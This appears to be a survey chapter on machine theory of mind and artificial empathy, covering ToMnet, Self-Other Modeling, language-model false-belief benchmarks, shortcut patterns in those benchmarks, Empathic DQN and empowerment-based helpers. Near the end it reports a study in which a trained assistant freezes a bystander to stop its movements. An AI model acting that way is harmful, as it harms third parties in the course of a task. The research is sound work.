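Training consists of many short prediction tasks. In each one, ToMnet receives a few past episodes of an agent it has not met before, plus the opening steps of a new episode, and must predict what the agent will do next. The agents differ in their goals and how much they can see, so ToMnet must learn to work out what a new agent is like from little evidence rather than memorise one pattern of behaviour. Researchers call this meta-learning.

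Three connected networks share the work:

character = f(past episode 1) + f(past episode 2) + …

mental state = g(current episode so far, character)

prediction = h(current state, character, mental state)

The character net f turns each past episode into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together. If the agent were a cat, the sum might capture that it usually heads for food. The mental-state net g does the same for the current episode, and its output might reflect that the cat was outside when someone moved its bowl. The prediction net h uses both lists and the current scene to give a probability for each possible next step, for each object the agent might pick up and for the squares it will visit. Training adjusts all three networks together to reduce the errors in these predictions. Nobody labels any number as a preference or a belief, so the lists hold whatever improves the predictions.

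In one experiment, agents moved around an 11 × 11 grid with four coloured objects. Most lost 0.01 per step, but a fifth lost 0.5, so they generally took whatever was closest. ToMnet learned to distinguish the two groups after seeing a single path. If an agent had gone out of its way for a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would do so again from any starting point. If it had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would next take a nearby one, whichever object that was. Inverse reinforcement learning makes the same kind of inference from a cat's detour round a puddle, but ToMnet had no built-in formula for trading effort against reward.

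Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained ToMnet on 120 deep RL agents, which are RL agents controlled by neural networks. Some were blind, some could see the squares around them but had no memory, and some could both see and remember. ToMnet then inferred the types of 120 new agents from their past behaviour. It also split the memoryless agents into two groups that the researchers had not known about, based on whether they explored by following walls on the right or the left.

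### The false-belief test in a grid world

In the researchers' version of the Sally-Anne test, agents had to reach a star before collecting their favourite object. When an agent stepped on the star, the other objects had a 10% chance of instantly swapping places. The agent could see only two squares in each direction, so it missed any swap farther away.

The researchers steered agents past their favourite object and on to the star, then compared the agents' behaviour with and without a swap. If the swap happened within view, the agent became much less likely to turn back towards the object's old position. If it happened out of view, the agent's next step did not change. ToMnet predicted this pattern even though its input included the whole grid and every swap. However, it predicted that distant swaps would have some effect on the agent, so its boundary between the two cases was less sharp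 than the real one. Its predictions followed much the same pattern when its training data contained no swaps.

ToMnet therefore did not treat other agents as having all the information it had, which was the mistake made by the robot that treated the cat as having seen its bowl and bed change places. It also could not have memorised how agents react to swaps, because it had never encountered one. But the simple rule that an agent's next step depends on what lies near it would produce most of this result. An observer could follow that rule without representing the agent as having any particular belief about where the object is.

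A further experiment partly addresses this objection. The researchers trained the agents to report their estimate of each object's location, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports from behaviour alone. ToMnet correctly predicted outdated reports after swaps that the agents had not seen. However, it needed the agents' actual reports as training data, and Rabinowitz and colleagues expect this method to fail outside the laboratory, where nobody has such access to other minds. They also attribute little of the false-belief result to the architecture, because they think such abilities can arise simply from watching competent agents with a limited view of the world.

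### Using one's own policy to understand another

ToMnet resembles the "theory-theory" of human mind-reading because it only watches other agents and never acts, so its general model of them isn't based on its own behavior. In the same year, *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) proposed a counterpart to the simulation account called Self-Other Modeling, in which an agent infers another player's goal by working out what its own goal would have been if it had acted the same way.

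The agent already has a network f that turns a situation and a goal into actions. It uses this network in two ways:

acting: f(own position, own goal, guess at the other's goal)

inferring: f(other's position, guess at the other's goal, own goal)

The weights are identical in both cases, and only the inputs are swapped. When the other player moves, the agent keeps the weights fixed and adjusts its guess at the other's goal until the network makes the observed move more likely. It usually makes ten such adjustments per step, then uses the best guess in its own next decision. This is inverse planning with the observer's own policy instead of a hand-written planner. The agent settles on a single most likely goal rather than keeping a probability for each.

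The researchers tried the method in three games. In the first, two players collected coins of three colours. Each player had one goal colour, which the other could not see, and both received the same reward at the end:

R = (coins of player 1's colour)² + (coins of player 2's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

If the pair collects four coins of each goal colour, both players receive 16 + 16 = 32. If they collect two coins of the third colour in place of two of player 2's, both receive 16 + 4 − 4 = 16. A player that cannot tell its partner's colour from the third colour therefore loses much of the possible reward. Agents using Self-Other Modeling picked up clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour. Agents using any of three comparison methods picked up about as many of each. Two of those methods could predict the partner's next move about half the time, but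 the agents did not learn to use the predictions to make better choices.

The second game was competitive. Two players needed some of the same scarce items to complete different recipes, and only one could succeed. Agents with Self-Other Modeling won about 75–80% of their games against the comparison methods, which won about 15–20%. The Self-Other Modeling agents inferred goals the same way as in the coin game, but beat their opponents instead of helping their partners because the rewards differed.

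Across all three games, the agents had guessed the right goal by the end of about 60–80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, they made most of their correct guesses within the first five steps.

### The cost of assuming that others are like oneself

These results depend on the players being built alike. They chose from the same actions and drew their goals from the same list, so the other player's goal was always one the agent could consider. Raileanu and colleagues left the study of players with different actions, rewards or roles for future work.

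The problem begins to appear in their third game, where one player had to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walked through to a goal. An agent could use its own policy to interpret its partner's behavior only after it had learned both roles. Self-Other Modeling still performed best on average, but its lead over two of the comparison methods was smaller than in the other games.

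The gap between a cleaning robot and a cat is much larger. If the robot can only consider dust and its charger as goals, more observation does not correct its belief that the cat wants to charge. Each time the cat visits a warm patch of floor beside the charger, the robot becomes more confident in that belief. The method also has no good way to handle false beliefs, because both players see the whole grid and the agent works out the other's view from the same map it uses for its own.

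ToMnet avoids this error because it can learn about agents unlike itself, but it needs a large population of them to learn from. An agent that simulates others can start with only its own behaviour. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) proposes combining these advantages by having a machine simulate others with its own thinking when it has no evidence about them, then keep updating its model with experience. This seems sensible where the first guess does little harm, but a robot may have to act on its guess before the cat's behaviour can correct it.

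### Finding the agents in the first place

ToMnet and Self-Other Modeling were told which thing in the scene was an agent. A robot in a living room also has to work out that the cat has goals and the curtain moving in the draught does not. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) try to identify agents and infer their goals together. They propose that an RL agent can use itself as an example of an agent. If it can predict part of the scene by supposing that something like itself is acting there, that part probably contains an agent.

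The method starts with an RL agent trained on some unrelated task. This agent has an encoder, which turns an image of the scene into a description of its state, a transition model, which predicts the next state after each action, and a Q-network, which says how valuable each predicted state is. The observing system starts with copies of these networks. It then watches a new scene without being told what anyone's actions or rewards are, and repeats four steps:

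1. It encodes the current scene as a state s, as the hypothetical agent might perceive it.
2. It predicts the next state for each action a that this agent could take.
3. It values these states and converts the values into action probabilities P(a), using the same exponential rule as inverse planning.
4. It averages the predictions over the actions and compares the result with what actually happens next.

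The average in the last step is

p(s′ | s, agent) = Σ P(a) × q(s′ | s, a)

where q is the transition model and the sum runs over all actions. Training adjusts the copied networks to shrink the mismatch between this prediction and the observed next state. One penalty keeps the weights close to those of the original agent, so that the system cannot drift into a theory of behaviour unrelated to its own. Another discourages spreading the probability evenly over all actions, which would make the hypothetical agent look as if it wanted nothing.

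Kuhn and colleagues tested the method in a 15 × 15 grid. The original agent had learned to collect three pieces of food. The system then watched another agent, which had learned to walk to the lower-left edge, while a decoy wandered at random. To test whether the system had worked out this agent's policy despite the decoy, the researchers had it play the edge game using the values it had inferred. Over five runs, it did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and came close to the agent it had watched.

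This first result is encouraging, but the case was easy because the decoy moved at random, and a method that looks for purposeful movement should fit random movement poorly. A ball rolling downhill or a robot arm repeating a fixed motion would be a harder test, because both move predictably without choosing anything. The experiment also compares the system with a random walk and a trained agent, but not with a copy that starts from random weights, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the original agent's knowledge. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that they selected a similar original agent by hand and did not test what happens as the two agents become less alike. They also have not yet tested scenes with several real agents or a limited view.

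The method assumes that others plan roughly as the observer does, which avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result and rules out the perverse cat. But the observer then interprets everyone else by its own habits, and a person who procrastinates may plan very differently from a Q-network.

So far, artificial empathy is only cognitive empathy. Kuhn and colleagues hope eventually to combine the observer's policy with the policies it infers, which they say would give the system a propensity to care for other agents. They haven't yet chosen the function that would combine the policies and determine how much weight the other agent's policy gets.

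### What language models get right

Language models such as GPT-5 and Claude do not have to pick agents out of a scene, because a story names them. The models first learn to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. Their later training is largely RL, in which the model writes an answer, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to write the kinds of answers that get higher rewards. For questions with a definite answer, a simple program can check the result and give the reward. Researchers have used this method to train "reasoning models", which write out a chain of steps before they answer.

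In the standard test, the model reads a story and answers questions about what a character believes. A first-order question asks where Sally thinks the marble is, and a second-order question asks where Anne thinks Sally thinks it is. Some tests go up to the fourth order, which most people find hard to follow even on paper. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (April 2025), Lu, Zhang and colleagues reported that GPT-4o answered 46% of 600 fourth-order questions correctly and DeepSeek-v3 answered 59%. On Hi-ToM, a mixed set that runs from plain factual questions to the fourth order, they scored 69% and 70%. Both models date from 2024, so these results are for an earlier generation.

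Making small changes to a story has been a better test than average scores of whether a model tracks the characters' mental states. If the basket and the box are made of clear glass, Sally can see where the marble went, so the usual answer, that she will look in the basket, is wrong. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3, which passed ordinary false-belief tasks, failed after changes that look trivial to people. Cuzzolin's June 2026 overview of the field finds that most authors are sceptical about language models' theory of mind, though some of the work behind that view tested models as old as LLaMA2 and GPT-4o.

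Reasoning models have weakened the objection. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave models including GPT-5 and Claude psychological tests, such as first- and second-order Sally-Anne stories and stories involving sarcasm or bluffing. They also wrote new stories based on Ullman's types of alteration, because his originals were public and might have been in the models' training data. The reasoning models were consistently more robust than the others to changes in wording or details.

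The researchers think these models have become more reliable at finding the right solution but have not acquired a new kind of social reasoning. The experiment cannot fully settle this, because Claude was the only model in which they could switch the reasoning off, and the other models differ in many ways besides whether they reason. Still, anyone who cites the 2023 failures as evidence about reasoning models needs to repeat the test.

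### From knowing a belief to predicting an action

An assistant that can say what a person believes may still fail to use the answer. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, measured this with a test called SimpleToM, which has several questions about the same story. A story of this type might describe a shopper who picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. The questions would be whether she knows the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or complain to the staff, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable.

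In an October 2026 report, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with about 8 billion weights, correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about what characters know. It correctly predicted only 28.9% of their actions and correctly judged 26.2% of the actions. Its overall score of 51.5% obscures this gap. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The model's 28.9% score therefore means it favoured the wrong answer when predicting actions, presumably the one that would fit a character who knew what the reader knows.

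The researchers then tested whether the model lacked the ability or did not use it. A reminder about the character's mental state raised Llama's score for predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. Adding a little training on an answered question from the same type of story brought the score to 69.7%. So the model could often make the connection with help. As in Meffert's experiment on psychopathy, a test that includes such a prompt would hide the failure that occurs without one.

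The help worked better on some tasks than on others. When the researchers instead showed Llama an answered example, its score for predicting behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its score for judging behaviour fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. On DynToM, where characters' mental states change over time, answered examples raised its score from 19.7% to only 32.6%. Saxena and colleagues also caution that an improvement does not prove the model already had the knowledge, since an answered example supplies information as well as prompting the model to use what it knows.

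The study tested only three small models with freely available weights, so the size of the gap it found between recognising mental states and applying them is weak evidence about the leading commercial systems of 2026. The gap also varied by test, from 21 to 72 percentage points on SimpleToM to no more than 9 on OpenToM, and on DynToM one model did better at applying mental states than at recognising them. The study still establishes that a high score for naming beliefs cannot replace a test of how the model uses them.

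### Can reinforcement learning teach theory of mind?

If RL makes models better at mathematics, it might also make them better at understanding people. Lu and colleagues trained five versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on 3,200 questions about stories. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and in the required format. The Hi-ToM-style questions in the training set went up to the third order. On 600 new fourth-order questions, the best model's accuracy rose from 18% to 94.5%, well above GPT-4o's, and the smallest model's rose from 24% to 86%.

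A model with half a billion weights is unlikely to have learned to track fourth-order beliefs, and the written reasoning is another reason for doubt. The models with 3 billion weights or fewer wrote much less after training. The 1.5-billion model shortened its answers by 88% while its score on Hi-ToM doubled. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the correct answers, worked about as well as RL. The larger models wrote coherent accounts of who knew what, and these accounts helped another model answer the questions. But the small models' results suggest that the questions can be answered without such an account.

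Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested transfer more strictly. They trained seven copies of the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, one on each combination of three question sets, and tested them on other questions. Training on conversations from FANToM raised the score on similar questions from 27% to 91.5%. When the model had to list every character who knew a certain fact, its score fell slightly, from 43.0% to 40.9%. On OpenToM, which none of the copies had trained on, they scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the original model.

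The order of the questions gives the clearest sign that the model had learned the test. The table gives the percentages Sarangi and Salam reported for Hi-ToM in July 2025.

| Training questions | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First order only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
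| First to third order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The untrained model did best on first-order questions, as one would expect. After training on the first three orders, the same model did best on the fourth, which it had not been trained on. Training on the fourth order alone nearly halved its score on the first. Someone who could follow what Anne thinks Sally thinks would not lose track of what Sally thinks. Sarangi and Salam suspected that the model had learned a pattern in how a program generated the stories.

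### The shortcut, and training without it

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found such a pattern in Hi-ToM. If a question asks where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, the answer is nearly always where the beans were when Nathan, the first person named, left the scene. This rule ignores Emma and Jack, but it gives the right answer to 95% of all Hi-ToM questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions. That would explain why Sarangi and Salam's model did best on the questions that should have been hardest.

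To look for similar shortcuts elsewhere, Zhong and colleagues asked a language model to propose some and tested each one on questions the model had not seen. They flagged a benchmark if a shortcut beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points, or if superficial features such as answer length predicted the correct answer too well. They flagged four of the eight benchmarks they examined: Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and ToMi. Sarangi and Salam had taken all their training questions from the first three, and Lu and colleagues reported improvements in theory of mind only on tests from these four. The apparent transfer in Lu and colleagues' study may therefore be partly a transfer of shortcuts.

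Training on flawed questions also did harm. In results from June 2026, reinforcement learning on ExploreToM raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on ExploreToM from 62.0% to 94.3% but lowered its score on Hi-ToM from 43.6% to 35.3%.

The researchers then trained on the four sets that had passed their checks. On OpenToM, RL with written reasoning raised the same model's score from 46.4% to 89.1%, compared with 83.1% for supervised fine-tuning. RL without written reasoning reached only 78.7%, so working through the story seemed to help on these questions, unlike on Lu and colleagues'. When the researchers trained only on first-order questions, the model scored 95.0% on first-order questions and 74.3% on second-order ones. The lower second-order score is what one would expect if the model is following beliefs and not a trick in the wording.

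They also made small changes to the stories that changed the correct answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". The RL-trained model's score on OpenToM fell from 89.1% to 81.2%, while the fine-tuned model's fell from 83.1% to 66.0%. The scores on the altered stories are better evidence than the original scores, because a model that relied on some unnoticed cue would tend to keep giving the old answer.

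The model also improved on other test sets, but by much less. After RL on OpenToM, its score rose from 67.5% to 70.4% on a set of conversations called ToMATO and from 62.0% to 71.0% on ExploreToM. The ExploreToM gain is less informative because that set is one of those with shortcuts. Supervised fine-tuning on the same stories lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8%. RL on carefully chosen questions thus seems to teach the model something that carries over to new stories, though it gained 43 points on one test and only 3 on another. All three studies trained small Qwen2.5 models, and larger ones may generalise better.

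Better answers to such questions would not show how the model behaves, because all three studies rewarded and scored answers about characters in stories. A model that predicted the shopper would buy the sour milk would have earned the same reward whether it then used that prediction to warn her or to sell her more sour milk.

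## Imagining oneself in another agent's place

A correct guess about what someone wants helps that person only if it affects what the agent does. Bussmann and colleagues proposed a simple way to make this connection, Empathic Deep Q-Learning, for the robot that might vacuum up the cat. The robot imagines trading places with the cat, estimates how good that position would be for itself, and includes this estimate when it values its own actions.

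### Swapping places

The method extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns the values Q(s, a) by temporal-difference learning. The agent trains two networks. Q estimates ordinary, self-centred value, while Q_emp estimates a mixture of the agent's own value and the other's. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q_emp, or sometimes a random one so that it keeps exploring.
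2. It receives a reward r and observes the new state s′.
3. It updates Q towards y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the usual DQN target.
4. It builds a swapped version of s′, in which it stands where the other agent is and the other agent stands in its place. It then uses Q to value the best action there.
5. It updates Q_emp towards a weighted average of the two values.

The target in the last step is

(1 − λ)y + λγ max Q(swapped state, a′)

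where λ is the weight on the other agent. Bussmann and colleagues use a "selfishness" parameter instead, which equals 1 − λ. At λ = 0 the agent is an ordinary DQN, and at λ = 1 it pursues only what it takes to be the other's reward.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The robot makes a move, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state whose best action is worth 10 to it, so y = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the move leaves the cat about to come to harm, the robot would expect no further reward in the cat's position, so the swapped value is 0 and the target is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0 = 5. If the cat is safe and the swapped value is 10, the target is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. An ordinary DQN would value both moves at 10. The safe move's target is below 10 only because the formula includes no reward for the cat at the current step.

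Both parts of the target come from Q rather than Q_emp, so the robot considers the cat's position one step ahead, then values everything after that as a selfish agent would. It also misjudges the danger, because the swapped scene puts a cat where the robot was, and Q was trained only on cats that wander at random. The estimate therefore leaves out what a robot heading straight for the cat would do next.

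### The cat and the batteries

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method in two small grid worlds, with five runs of each setting. In the first, the robot's only task was to stay in operation, and it earned 1 per step for up to 500 steps. A cat moved around the grid at random. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right of the other harmed it. The episode ended if the robot was harmed, while a harmed cat was removed from the grid. The reward function included no term for the cat.

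Less selfish robots hurt the cat less often but took longer to learn to survive. Survival was easier for selfish robots because hurting the cat removed the only thing that could hurt them. With enough training, the less selfish robots did learn to survive and leave the cat alone.

In the second world, a robot and a human shared nine batteries. The first battery was worth 1.0 to whoever took it, and each further one was worth 0.1 less to the same collector. A robot that took all nine would earn 5.4. If it took five and left four, it would earn 4.0 and the human 3.4, for a total of 7.4. Bussmann and colleagues measured how fairly the two shared as

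equality = 2 × (smaller total) / (sum of both totals)

Equality is 0 when one side takes everything and 0.92 when the split is five to four. It was highest at λ = 0.5. More selfish robots took more batteries, and at λ = 0.75 the robot ended up with fewer than the human, who moved at random. Equality should peak at equal weights when both sides value batteries on the same scale, so the result is little help in choosing the right weight for a robot and a cat.

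### What empathy adds to a penalty

The researchers also trained ordinary DQNs with hand-written corrections. One lost 100 points whenever it hurt the cat, and another had its battery reward multiplied by the current equality score. The cat penalty reduced harm too, so a designer who already knows what to penalise might not need the swap.

The advantage of empathy should be that it helps a robot avoid harms nobody listed, such as hitting a hamster, because the robot can imagine itself in the place of whatever it meets. Neither experiment tested this, because each had only one other agent and the same kind of harm throughout. A better test would train the robot around a cat and then put a different animal in the room.

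The robot also needs some experience of harm to generalise from. In the first experiment, it learned that collisions are bad because the cat could hurt it, but a real cat could not hurt a robot vacuum cleaner in that way. If only the robot could do damage, Q would not reflect how bad it is to be damaged. The robot would then see nothing wrong with being in the cat's position, so imagining itself there would not protect the cat.

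The approach is more plausible for dangers that the agent and others share, such as falling from a height. Bussmann and colleagues also suggest rewarding an agent for visiting situations that resemble those of others, so that it bases its estimates on experience, although learning about injuries this way would require the robot to be injured first.

### Golden, silver and platinum rules

The experiments relied on information that a household robot would not have. The program located the cat even when the cat was outside the five-by-five patch that the robot could see, and it generated the view the robot would have from the cat's position. Bussmann and colleagues hope that object detection and a learned model of the world could eventually do both.

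The method also assumes that the other agent likes what the robot likes, and this assumption is harder to remove. Because the method follows the golden rule, "do unto others as you would have them do unto you", a robot rewarded for charging might drag a cat to a power socket, much as people can wrongly assume that others share their preferences.

Bussmann and colleagues considered two other rules as fixes but tested neither. The silver rule is not to do to others what you would not want done to yourself. An agent could approximate it by projecting only its negative rewards, which assumes that agents differ more in what they enjoy than in what damages them. Such a robot would not drag the cat to the socket. But the fix depends on how the designer writes the reward. In the cat experiment, the robot never received a negative reward because harm only stopped its positive rewards, so a silver-rule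 agent would have had nothing to project.

The platinum rule is to treat others as they would like to be treated. To follow it, the robot would have to learn the cat's tastes, for instance by inverse reinforcement learning, and distinguish what the cat wants from what it does by mistake. A more modest version would let the other agent signal when something has gone badly wrong for it. The robot could use these signals to learn which of its own rewards apply to which agents. A penalty for physical damage probably applies to most creatures with bodies, and a reward for eating a certain food to few.

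When several other agents are present, the agent also has to combine its estimates for them. Averaging these estimates would make it roughly utilitarian, while using only the lowest would make it focus on whoever is worst off.

### Thirty imaginary tasks

Another fix is to judge the other's position by a more general standard than the agent's own task. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, gave their agent 30 imaginary tasks, each with its own randomly generated rewards between 0 and 1. The agent learns a value function Qᵢ for each imaginary task from the experience it gathers on its real task. A position that is good for many random tasks is probably good for someone whose goals are unknown.

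The agent uses these values in two ways:

side-effect penalty = average of max(0, Qᵢ(s, nothing) − Qᵢ(s, a))

empathy term = average of [Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, nothing)]

Here "nothing" means taking no action for one step, and s_other is the scene from the other agent's position. The penalty counts only losses, but the empathy term also counts gains. Because the comparison is with taking no action at that moment, the agent is penalized once for breaking something, not again at every later step. Its total reward is its ordinary reward minus the weighted penalty plus the weighted empathy term, all divided by the average of the two weights.

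The tests are based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. On a small grid, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and lost 0.01 per step. It could walk, wait, or smash all adjacent vats at once.

Suppose smashing an empty vat lowers the average value of the imaginary tasks by 1, and freeing a person raises the average value of the person's position by 7. With both weights at 10, smashing changes the agent's reward by about −1 when the vat is empty and about +6 when someone is inside. Saving a few steps adds only thousandths of a point to the reward, so the agent should walk round the empty vat and smash the occupied one.

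Tong and colleagues tested six scenes, with six runs each, and removed the terms in turn. The table gives the percentages of people rescued and vats left intact at the end of training. The detour scene appears twice because it has both a person to rescue and vats worth sparing.

| Scene | Task reward only | Plus penalty | Plus empathy | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People rescued** | | | | |
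| Person near the direct route | 98.7 | 0.3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Person off to the side | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Person among vats in a C shape | 0.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Rescue with a detour | 3.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| **Vats left intact** | | | | |
| Empty vat on the direct route | 3.8 | 99.5 | 0.7 | 99.2 |
| Empty vats in a C shape | 49.9 | 66.6 | 49.7 | 66.6 |
| Rescue with a detour | 97.3 | 100.0 | 56.1 | 51.9 |

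The agent with only the task reward rescued nearly everyone in one scene, because the vat was in its way, and almost nobody in the others, which is a good reason not to infer concern from a single rescue. The agent with only the side-effect penalty left people in their vats. The agent with only the empathy term saved them but also smashed the empty vat on the direct route, because there was nobody inside for the empathy term to take into account.

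Using both terms together gave the best results overall, but they fell slightly short of the paper's claim that the agent avoided side effects in every scene. In the C-shaped scene, a third of the empty vats were destroyed. In the detour scene, adding the penalty saved no more vats than the empathy term alone.

Empathic DQN did worse on the same scenes. It rescued people whose vats were close to its own route but did poorly when a rescue required a detour, and it did not spare empty vats. Tong and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that both agents have the same task. The weights could also explain part of the gap. When both weights in Tong and colleagues' method are 10, the agent's own task counts for a tenth as much as either added term, while Empathic DQN at λ = 0.5 counts both sides equally. A comparison at matched weights would be more informative.

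The imaginary tasks remove the need for shared tastes, but the agent still assumes that others have the same abilities it does. The agent also learned about confinement from experience, because a vat traps it too if it walks in. Tong and colleagues included this feature to give the agent a basis for empathy. They also let the agent see the whole grid and kept the other person still. They acknowledge that the setting is too simple and that the agent does not understand morality.

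### Keeping another's options open

A position that scores well on many random tasks is usually one that leaves an agent many options. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021), the helper's only objective was already to maximise the choice available to another agent, the leader, without guessing what the leader wants. With this objective, the robot could open the cupboard for the cat without deciding whether the cat wants its food or its bed.

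The simplest measure of choice is the number of states that the leader can reach within n steps. A second measure also takes account of how likely the leader is to reach each one:

choice = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

This is the entropy of the leader's future state. If the cat is equally likely to end up on any of four squares, its choice is 2 bits. If it will be on one square with probability 0.7 and on each of the others with probability 0.1, its choice is 1.36 bits, although it can reach four squares in both cases. The researchers hold the helper's actions fixed because otherwise the helper could raise the score just by moving more.

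The argument for giving the leader more options is that most goals then become easier to reach. Franzmeyer and colleagues rely on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that under certain symmetries, optimal behaviour for most reward functions keeps more options open. Increasing the leader's options is therefore reasonable when the helper knows nothing about the leader's goals, but it isn't guaranteed to help any particular leader.

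In one test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Helpers that looked far enough ahead did this, although they got no reward for the apple. In a foraging game, the two had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's actual reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers better than helpers trained on its actual reward did. The researchers suspect this is because how much choice the leader has changes at every step, whereas the actual reward mostly arrives when a pursuer catches the leader.

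For foraging and tag, the researchers used the entropy of the leader's next action as a shortcut, and calculated it from the leader's own policy instead of having the helper estimate it from observation. These results therefore show that the objective can work, but not yet that a helper could pursue it by watching an agent whose policy it doesn't know.

The method also worked in a test that did not involve movement through space. A helper handed out three types of resource to two consumers, each of whom wanted only two of them. Consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the helper acted at random, 8% when it knew their rewards, and 7–8% when it maximised their choice.

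Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, let an agent consider what others will be able to achieve after it has finished. When it reaches the end of its task in state s′, it receives a bonus of

γc Σ P(V) V(s′)

Each V is a possible value function for whoever comes next, P(V) is its probability, and the caring coefficient c sets the weight of the bonus. The agent does not have to settle on one guess about the others' goals, but someone has to supply the possible value functions, and the researchers leave open how to obtain a realistic set.

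In one example of caring coefficients, two agents needed the same key to enter a factory and build a box. In the version where both acted at once, the caring agent received the other's expected reward at each step, multiplied by its caring coefficient, c. With c below about 0.011, it left with the key, scoring −24 while the other scored −123. With a larger c, it returned the key, and the scores became −25 and −33. Returning the key lowered its own score by 1 point and raised the other's by 90, so a coefficient just above 1/90 was enough. With c above 1, it let the other go first, and the scores were −33 and −25. The total was unchanged, but the caring agent now had the lower score, which hints at how others could exploit it.

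One of their variants needs less knowledge of others' tastes. It rewards the agent for finishing in a state from which others can still start using their skills, without estimating how much they would enjoy the results. Another variant is more cautious about helping. It replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than it found them but gains nothing by improving their position. This is close to the silver rule.

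In one example, several agents want to play with a doll. With the ordinary bonus, the caring agent leaves the doll nearer to most of them, but with the cautious variant it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of them. Since the agent receives either bonus only at the end, it might avoid finishing if it expects to leave others badly off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this will not happen if every step is penalized and the agent does not discount future rewards.

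Assistants based on language models can use the same idea. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how strongly a person's actions influence what happens later. They took programs written by people, cut each one at a random point, and used a language model to find the longest predictable stretch that followed. They trained the assistant to write that stretch and then stop, leaving the programmer to decide what comes next.

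In a user study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. It also made 38% fewer suggestions, so people may have liked it partly because it interrupted them less. Still, this is evidence from real users, which the grid-world studies lack.

### When more options do not help

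*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives conditions under which empowering people serves their goals. If the assistant looks far enough ahead and people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, maximising empowerment guarantees a minimum for the square of their average reward. Real goals are not spread so evenly, and extra options can do harm. Opening a balcony door gives a cat more places to go, but it could fall to the street. Someone who plans to save for a trip but keeps ordering takeaways might be better off without the delivery app. The guarantee also covers only the average over many possible goals, so it may not help a person whose goal is unusual.

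A helper that looks only a short way ahead can get in the leader's way. Franzmeyer and colleagues placed the leader's apple at the end of a dead-end corridor, which the leader could enter without help. Some helpers with a short look-ahead blocked the entrance, because a dead end offers few choices. Measuring choice by entropy can make this worse for a leader that knows what it wants. A cat one step from its bowl will almost certainly take that step, so by this measure it has almost no choice, far less than a cat that cannot decide where to go.

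Helpers that looked further ahead and gave more weight to the future kept out of the way. But an earlier method that maximises empowerment was sensitive to look-ahead in a different way. It opened the door in the switch test only when it looked two to five steps ahead, and left the corridor clear only when it looked one or two steps ahead, so only a two-step look-ahead worked for both. A designer who did not know about the apple would have had no obvious reason to choose that setting.

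Increasing one person's options can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put an assistant, its user and a bystander in 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids with boxes that could block the way. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared how much influence the bystander had over its own future with each trained assistant and with one that acted at random.

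The bystander lost influence in 27–56% of layouts when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and in 49–96% when it inferred the user's goal, depending on what the assistant could do. Both extremes, 27% and 96%, came from the condition in which the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze it to stop them. The empowerment-maximising assistant assumed that the bystander moved at random, so its calculations already allowed for the disturbance. The percentages don't show how much influence the bystander lost in each layout.

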